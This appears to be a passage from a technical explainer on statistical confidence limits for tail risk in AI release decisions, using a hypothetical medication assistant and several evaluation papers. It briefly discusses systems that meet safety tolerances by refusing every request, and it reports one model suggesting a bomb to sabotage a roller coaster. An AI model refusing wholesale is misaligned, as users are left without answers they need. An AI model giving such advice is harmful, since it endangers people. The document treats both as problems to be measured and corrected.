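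The Swiss insurance economist Martin Eling recommends narrow cover, low limits and scenario-based pricing, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Some in the industry want the US government to cover losses beyond what insurers can bear. If it did, it could require insurers to estimate their losses from specified AI failures, as it already does for a hypothetical bomb in Atlanta. Comparing those estimates would show how many policies depend on the same few models.

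## Confidence limits, release decisions and later checks

A test of 10,000 replies has only ten replies in the worst 0.1%, so the estimate of ES at 99.9% depends heavily on chance. The medication assistant's true ES is 19. If its tests record which users are frail, the estimate is about 10 in the 37% of tests with no error to a frail user, and about 28 or more in the 26% with at least two. An operator who released the assistant whenever the estimate was below 15 would release it after more than a third of tests.

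An upper confidence limit allows for this kind of luck. The method for calculating a 95% upper limit gives a value at or above the true ES in at least 95% of tests.

### Upper limits for bounded losses

For any fixed c, Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression c + E[(L − c)⁺]/(1 − α) is at or above ES, which gives a simple upper limit. If no loss can exceed b, the excess over c is at most b − c, and it is zero unless the loss is above c. Therefore

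ES(α) ≤ c + (b − c) × P(L > c)/(1 − α).

Because P(L > c) is a proportion, the binomial distribution gives an exact upper limit for it at any sample size. For the medication assistant, take c = 10 and b = 100, so that only errors in replies to frail users count. One such error in 10,000 replies gives an upper limit of 0.0474% on their probability, which puts the upper limit on ES at 99.9% at 10 + 90 × 0.474 = 53.

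| Replies tested | Errors to frail users | Estimated ES at 99.9% | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | at most 10 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 19 | 53 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 19 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 19 | 21 |

The evaluator has to choose c before seeing the results. Someone who tries many values and reports the lowest limit has less than 95% confidence in it. An evaluator who wants to try five values can compute each limit at 99% confidence, which gives at least 95% confidence that all five limits hold.

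Other methods avoid the choice of c by putting an upper limit on the whole loss distribution. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe one that uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability 1 − δ, the true share of losses above any level differs from the share in the sample by at most

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

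For 10,000 replies and 95% confidence, ε is 1.4 percentage points. This is larger than the 99.9% tail, which contains only 0.1% of replies, so the whole tail could consist of losses of 100, and the upper limit on ES is 100 regardless of the test results. The limit falls below 100 only with more than 1.8 million replies, and with ten million it is 58. A second method, which uses the Berk–Jones statistic, makes a smaller allowance in the extreme tail. Both methods give conservative limits, partly because they cover every tail level at once.

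Chen and colleagues prefer a normal approximation, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimated ES. Its confidence approaches 95% only as the sample grows, and the proof assumes a continuous loss distribution. It would fail badly for the medication assistant at a tail level of 99.9%. When a test of 10,000 replies contains no error to a frail user, the upper limit is at most 15, which is below the true ES of 19. This happens in 37% of tests, but a 95% limit should be too low in only 5%. The approximation is more reasonable in the paper's experiments, which used 6,000 calibration prompts and tail levels of at most 90%, and so had at least 600 cases in the tail.

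### Why unbounded losses need an assumption

The limit of 53 depends on 100 being the largest possible loss. Without a maximum, no method can give a finite upper limit on ES that holds for every loss distribution. Suppose one reply in a million causes a loss of x. A test of 10,000 replies has a 99% chance of containing no such reply, so the data usually look the same whether or not such replies are possible. But these replies add about x/1,000 to ES at 99.9%. Whatever limit the method gives, a large enough x puts the true ES above it.

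Instead of a maximum loss, an evaluator can assume, for example, a known variance or a known tail index above some threshold. Such assumptions concern losses larger than any in the test, so the test data cannot confirm them.

VaR does not have this problem. If 2,995 trials produce no failures, the exact version of the 3/n rule, which Srivastava also uses, gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The largest of 2,995 independent losses is therefore a 95% upper limit for VaR at 99.9%, however heavy the tail. This limit does not show how much worse the remaining 0.1% of losses are.

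### Choosing a prompt that meets a limit

Developers can also use upper limits to choose how a system behaves. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before each user's query. The method computes an upper limit on a chosen risk measure, such as VaR or ES, for each candidate prompt and keeps the prompts whose limit is within the tolerance. The operator can then pick the most helpful of these.

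The guarantee is that, with a stated probability, every remaining prompt is within the tolerance. Covering all the prompts at once is important because if 20 prompts were slightly over the tolerance and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The guarantee also assumes that the test queries are independent draws from the deployment distribution.

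In the main experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 prompts for the language model Flan-T5-XXL on 3,500 queries. To pass, a prompt had to keep the VaR of a toxicity score at the 92.5% level to at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. On new queries, the prompt with the best average helpfulness score exceeded this limit, while the best prompt that had passed stayed within it. When asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the model suggested a bomb when using the first prompt and refused when using the second.

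Zollo and colleagues also extended the method to cases where the mix of queries changes. They reweighted 40,000 scored queries to resemble 38,961 unscored ones from people who were trying to provoke harmful replies. The ordinary upper limit on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the actual median of 0.00083. The adjusted limit of 0.0154 was above the actual median, but almost 19 times as large. A median is much easier to bound than a tail. The adjustment also assumes that the same query leads to the same distribution of losses in both settings.

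### Conformal tail risk control

Conformal methods use past cases to set a cut-off so that a guarantee holds for new ones. They usually assume that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that a new case was equally likely to appear at any position among the past ones. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable, but draws from a changing population of users generally are not.

Chen and colleagues use such a cut-off to filter replies. An automated judge scores each candidate reply for toxicity, and the system shows only those that score below λ. If none does, the system declines to answer. To choose λ, the developer has people score several replies to each of a set of calibration prompts, then finds each prompt's worst human score among the replies that would pass. Raising λ lets more replies through, so it can't lower this worst score. The developer then picks the highest λ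 for which the upper limit on the ES of these worst scores is within the tolerance, both at that λ and at all lower values.

The guarantee holds even if the automated judge is inaccurate, because the limit uses human scores. With an inaccurate judge, though, the system has to generate more replies before one passes. The guarantee also requires that calibration prompts be drawn independently from the same distribution as future prompts. With the normal approximation, it holds only as the sample size approaches infinity.

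The experiment used 10,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic text, with 40 replies to each from Llama 2 7B. Chen and colleagues calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. All three kinds of upper limit kept ES within the tolerance, and the normal approximation required the fewest replies. But a toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it acted as the automated judge. The team repeated the test 15 times for two kinds of limit and three times for the third, and these are too few repeats to check a claim of 95% confidence.

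Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, have a different guarantee for ES. An earlier method, conformal risk control, keeps the average loss within a tolerance by adding one imaginary case with the largest possible loss to the calibration data. Yeh and colleagues do the same after replacing each loss L with c + (L − c)⁺/(1 − α), where c comes from separate data. The cut-off has to satisfy

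(sum of the N replaced losses + replaced maximum)/(N + 1) ≤ tolerance.

In the medication example with c = 10, one wrong reply to a frail user in 10,000 replies makes the left side 28, compared with 53 for the 95% upper limit. The figure is lower because the guarantee is weaker, covering the loss in the next case only when averaged over possible calibration data and next cases. A particular calibration can therefore leave ES above the tolerance, although the average over many calibrations will not exceed it. The method needs exchangeable, bounded losses that move in one direction as the cut-off changes.

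Filtering a finished model's outputs can make it much less useful, so Yeh and colleagues also build the calibration step into training. When they used this method to limit the financial risk of operating a battery, average performance was better than with calibration after training.

### Tail control when the data change

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop the assumption of exchangeable data. Their system adjusts the cut-off after every round. Let Rₜ be the loss in round t and cₜ the current threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The system computes

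sₜ = cₜ + (Rₜ − cₜ)⁺/(1 − α)

and changes the cut-off to

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ − γ × (sₜ − tolerance),

where γ is a step size. A severe loss therefore makes the filter stricter, and a run of harmless replies relaxes it. A second rule moves cₜ towards the value that would have worked best so far.

For bounded losses, the ES of the losses that occur over T rounds is at most the tolerance plus C/√T, even if an attacker chooses each query after seeing the cut-off. However, C grows quickly with the tail level. For losses between 0 and 1, the proof gives a C of about 15 at the 85% level, so the excess after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.15. At 99.9%, C is about 250,000, and the guarantee is not useful until about 60 billion rounds have passed. The method may do much better than this worst case in practice.

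The main experiment filtered replies from Llama 3.2-3B at the 85% level, with a tolerance of 0.1. The online method kept ES close to the tolerance whether the stream of replies was stable, increasingly toxic or subject to sudden jumps. A fixed cut-off, set on the first 1,000 cases, kept ES far below the tolerance and rejected many more replies than necessary. The experiment shows that adapting the cut-off can avoid needless refusals, but not that it prevents harm that a fixed cut-off would let through. In a second experiment, the method divided money between US shares and government bonds using data from 1991 to 2025. Tail losses stayed close to the tolerance over the whole period but rose somewhat in crises.

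The method requires knowing the loss in every round. An investor knows each day's loss, but the operator of the medication assistant rarely learns whether someone took a wrong dose. The guarantee also covers the whole run, so later caution can offset an early loss in the calculation even when that loss is a death.

### A release rule

A release decision can put these pieces together as follows.

1. Write down the loss, the unit, the tail level and the tolerance.
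2. Choose the version of the system and its safeguards using one set of data, then freeze them.
3. Test the frozen system on cases that played no part in the choice.
4. Compute the upper limit on ES for every value of the unobserved conditions that the evidence allows.
5. Release the system only if the highest of these limits is within the tolerance.

The first step guards against the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues describe. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the remaining risk at an acceptable level, but a provider who sets that level after the test can always set it above the measured risk.

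Suppose the tolerance for the medication assistant is 30 at 99.9%. A test finds 100 errors in 10,000 replies but does not record who the users are, and a survey shows that at most 2% of them are frail. If errors are equally common for all users, ES is

10 + 90 × (error rate × frail share)/0.001.

With an error rate of 1% and a frail share of 2%, ES is 28, which is within the tolerance. But the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1.18%, which gives an ES of 31, so the assistant narrowly fails. It would pass if at most 1.9% of users were frail. If frail users encountered errors twice as often as other users, it would pass only if fewer than about 0.9% of users were frail. The survey's 2% figure also has sampling error. If that figure is also a 95% upper limit, the combined confidence may be only 90%.

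If the evaluator knew that exactly 1% of users were frail, the same 100 errors would give an upper limit of 21, compared with 53 from counting errors to frail users directly. Almost all of the reduction comes from assuming that frail users and other users have equal error rates, so that assumption deserves more scrutiny than the statistics.

### READY

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI agents that do office work with some human review. A developer uses one set of cases to find the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target, then freezes the policy and tests it on other cases. The policy qualifies only if the lower confidence limit on its reliability meets the target. A developer who changes the policy after seeing the results needs a new set of cases. Repeated runs on one case do not count as separate cases, and cases from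 the same patient have to stay together in the analysis.

One study uses a clinical audit as its example. An agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and states its confidence. A clinician then reviews the answers with confidence below a cut-off. The study covered 16 agent systems and 750 cases. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was evidently a better guide to which answers were wrong.

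When nobody has measured how often reviewers succeed, Chatrath and colleagues assume a success rate and report the lowest value at which the system still qualifies. For example, if an agent handles 70% of cases alone and gets 90% of those right, reviewers have to get at least 97% of the remaining cases right to reach 92% overall, even before allowing for sampling error. A hospital can compare that figure with its own records.

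READY treats all failures alike unless the developer adds a limit on a severity-weighted loss, such as ES. Checking such a limit would take far more data than the clinical audit had. Even if all 750 cases were available for the final test, the worst 0.1% would be less than one case.

### R-BED

Srivastava's R-BED procedure, introduced earlier, adds rules for weak evidence. A claim that a failure rate is below a threshold counts as supported only if the threshold was set before the test and the upper confidence limit is at or below that threshold. If the limit is higher, as it can be when there is too little data, the claim is unresolved. An operator cannot fully deploy a system while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

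An operator may still run the system under restrictions. If the potential harm is severe, the restrictions must include a tested safeguard that prevents it from reaching people. Releasing the system to only 5% of users would not be enough, because those users would still face the same danger.

R-BED also requires evidence that safeguards work. In an invented test, 12 of 40 failures (30%) cause harm without a safeguard and 1 of 80 (1.25%) with it, a 24-fold reduction. Srivastava instead divides the upper confidence limit on the rate with the safeguard by the lower limit on the rate without it. This gives 0.41, so the test supports only about a 2.4-fold reduction. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards is valid only if they fail independently. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, both fail together 2% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% if they share a cause.

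The rule against giving a tail figure without a defensible loss distribution fits the evidence on unbounded losses. Where no such distribution exists, the record must describe at least one severe scenario for each serious harm and state whether the organisation could withstand it. Without that assessment, the claim that the organisation could withstand the scenario is unresolved. A scenario cannot show that a system is within an ES tolerance, so an operator who follows R-BED needs a second kind of tolerance, such as a maximum number of people harmed before someone can shut the system down. Srivastava notes that a record can meet every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

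### The case for and against upper limits

If approval depends on an upper limit, a developer cannot pass by testing too little. With point estimates, the medication assistant would meet a tolerance of 15 in more than a third of tests of 10,000 replies. It would pass smaller tests even more often, because they would be less likely to include an erroneous reply to a frail user. With upper limits, a safe system is usually more likely to be approved after more testing, so the developer has a reason to pay for larger tests.

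The main objection is that upper limits block systems that are safe enough. At a tolerance of 30, the assistant's true ES of 19 is acceptable. But a test of 10,000 replies that counts errors to frail users directly can never lead to approval, because even a perfect result gives an upper limit of 37. The developer needs about 70,000 replies for an 80% chance of approval. For rarer harms, the required test may be impossible, in which case the rule effectively bans release.

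Caution also has drawbacks once a system is in use. Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that a system can meet any tolerance by refusing every request, and that the resources needed to generate acceptable replies can grow without limit as the tolerance falls. Their method assigns zero loss to a refusal, but someone who gets no answer about a dose may guess. In the earlier comparison where users would err just as often without the assistant, refusals would lower the recorded loss without protecting anyone. A fairer test would count the harm that follows a refusal as part of the loss.

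These objections are better treated as reasons to use tighter limits, collect more cases from frail users, and count the harm of refusals. They do not justify going back to the point estimate for severe harms, since that would only hide the lack of data. The point estimate may be enough for small, reversible harms when the operator can soon correct a wrong release.

### Counting breaches after release

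After release, the operator can compare forecasts with actual losses. The simplest check is to count breaches, the periods in which the loss exceeds the VaR forecast. If the 99% VaR forecast is right, each period has about a 1% chance of a breach, so 250 periods should contain two or three. The chance of six or more would be 4%, so six breaches are fairly strong evidence that the forecast is too low.

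| True chance of a breach per period | Chance of six or more breaches in 250 periods |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 2% | 38% |
| 3% | 76% |
| 5% | 99% |

The check often misses moderate errors. If breaches are twice as common as they should be, it detects the problem only 38% of the time. It also needs 250 periods, which take about eight months with daily forecasts and almost 21 years with monthly ones. The calculation assumes that periods are independent, but one faulty update that lasts a week can cause seven breaches, so the operator should look at the dates and causes of breaches as well as the number.

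### Why expected shortfall is harder to check

A count of breaches does not measure their size, so it would stay the same if errors affecting frail users became a hundred times as harmful. Checking expected shortfall (ES) requires averaging the losses in the tail, and 250 periods at the 99% level provide only two or three such losses.

Evaluators also cannot rank ES forecasts on their own. They can rank forecasts of an average by squared error, because the true average has the lowest squared error in the long run. A similar score exists for VaR but not for ES alone. Scores do exist for VaR and ES together, so evaluators have to judge the two forecasts as a pair.

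Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula also provides a direct check of the ES forecast. The operator computes v + (L − v)⁺/(1 − α) for each observed loss L, where v is the VaR forecast, and averages the results. If both forecasts are right, the average should be close to the ES forecast. If v is wrong, the average tends to be too high, so a correct ES forecast can appear too low. For individual replies of the medication assistant at 99.9%, the standard deviation of this average is about 10 with 10,000 replies and 1 with a million. The operator therefore needs close to a million replies with known losses to tell an ES of 19 from one of 22.

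Checking the parts of the forecast separately is usually quicker than checking ES directly, because an operator needs far fewer cases to test the error rate, the share of frail users and the share of supervised answers. Williams and colleagues checked their Deployment Simulation forecasts this way. If every part is right, the remaining uncertainty is about how the parts depend on each other.

### Monitoring with few human labels

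Human reviewers can usually label only a small share of replies, while an automated judge can score all of them but makes mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. In its simplest form, their estimate is

average machine score on unlabelled replies + (average human score − average machine score on the same labelled replies).

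Suppose the judge flags 3% of 100,000 replies. People then check a random sample of 500 other replies. The judge flags 16 of these, and people confirm 10 of the 16 as errors and find no others. The correction is the human error rate minus the judge's, 2.0% − 3.2% = −1.2%, so the estimated error rate is 3% − 1.2% = 1.8%. Its standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 using only the human labels. The reduction is larger when people and the judge agree more often.

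The method raises an alarm when the lower limit on the average loss since release exceeds the upper limit on the average loss before release by more than a stated margin. For losses between 0 and 1, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator chooses. This holds however inaccurate the judge is, provided people label some randomly chosen replies in every period. Zhang and colleagues report that the method detected harmful changes sooner than existing methods in tests on images, language models and telecommunications.

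However, averaging the loss since release can delay the alarm. Suppose the loss doubles after 50 good weeks and the operator tolerates a 50% increase. Even with no sampling error, the running average passes that limit only after another 50 weeks. Restarting the average regularly would help, but the operator then has to divide the false-alarm allowance among the restarts.

The method also tracks the mean, which can stay almost the same while the tail gets much worse, for example when only frail users start to meet more errors. An operator could instead monitor the average of (L − c)⁺ for a fixed high c, since that is also a mean of bounded losses. A random sample of replies would rarely include a severe case, so reviewers should label more of the replies that look dangerous and weight the labels to correct for the oversampling.

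Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a way to monitor a system without needing a harm label at every step. Their model infers hidden levels of risk in the system's data, hardware and software from how the system interacts with its surroundings. It targets expected harm rather than tail risk, and its guarantees depend on assumptions about how hidden risk affects visible behaviour. If a frail user and a healthy one have identical conversations with the medication assistant, no one can tell from the conversations which user came to harm.

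### Harm that nobody reports

Missing reports make a forecast look too cautious. The reporting rates assumed earlier range from 10% of errors involving frail users to 0.1% of errors involving supervised users. At those rates, an operator who treats every unreported error as harmless would calculate a 99.9% ES of only 1.1. The correct forecast of 19 then looks 17 times too high, and the operator may relax a safeguard that is working.

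Dividing the number of reports by the reporting rate corrects for this, but the correction is only as accurate as the operator's estimate of the rate. If a follow-up of 30 errors involving frail users finds that three were reported, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 27%. The true number of errors could then be from about 4 to 47 times the number of reports. Reporting rates also change. A news story about a wrong dose can double a week's reports even if the assistant made no more errors than usual.

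When a safeguard depends on people, the operator can directly measure how many errors they catch. R-BED gives credit for human oversight only after a test with deliberately inserted errors at a realistic workload. A hospital could put wrong doses into simulated cases and count how many the nurses catch. If the nurses miss 20%, the operator knows that supervised users are less protected than the original loss of 1 implies, even if nobody has reported any harm.

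Evidence from before release also goes out of date. In R-BED, each piece of evidence has a review date and a list of the components it depends on. A major update to the model cancels any test result that depends critically on that model, and the claims that result supported become unresolved again. Small patches may require only a review. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules do not capture the combined effect of many small patches, so the operator has to set a limit on how much total change is allowed before a new test.
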